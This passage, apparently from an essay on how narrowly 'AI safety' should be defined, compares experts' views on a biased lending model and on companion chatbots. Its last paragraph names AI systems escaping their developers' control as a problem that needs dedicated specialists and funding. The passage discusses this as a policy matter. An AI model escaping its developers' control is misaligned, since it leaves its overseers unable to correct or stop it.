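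| Davies and Birtwistle | Yes, as an accidental harm | Regulators and auditors, with advice from affected borrowers |
| Kasirzadeh | Yes | Auditors and engineers who share reports of failures |
| Wang | It depends on the community | Each community, on the part it cares about |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | It is an old problem that AI may amplify | Mainly the institutions that already oversee lending |

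Leaving the model to another field does little harm if that field is ready to deal with it. The United States has banned discrimination in lending since the 1970s, and the EU's AI Act lists credit among its high-risk uses. Officials in both places would have legal grounds to examine the model even if nobody called it unsafe. No comparable body of law covered companion chatbots when they appeared, so a narrow definition could more easily leave their users without help.

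The best practical argument for a narrow definition comes from the same test. Banks have supervisors and employers have labour inspectors, but no older profession deals with AI systems that escape their developers' control. Somebody has to specialise in that problem, and they may need a protected budget because the value of their work is hard to measure. A government could protect that budget within a broad AI safety programme or give the work its own name.
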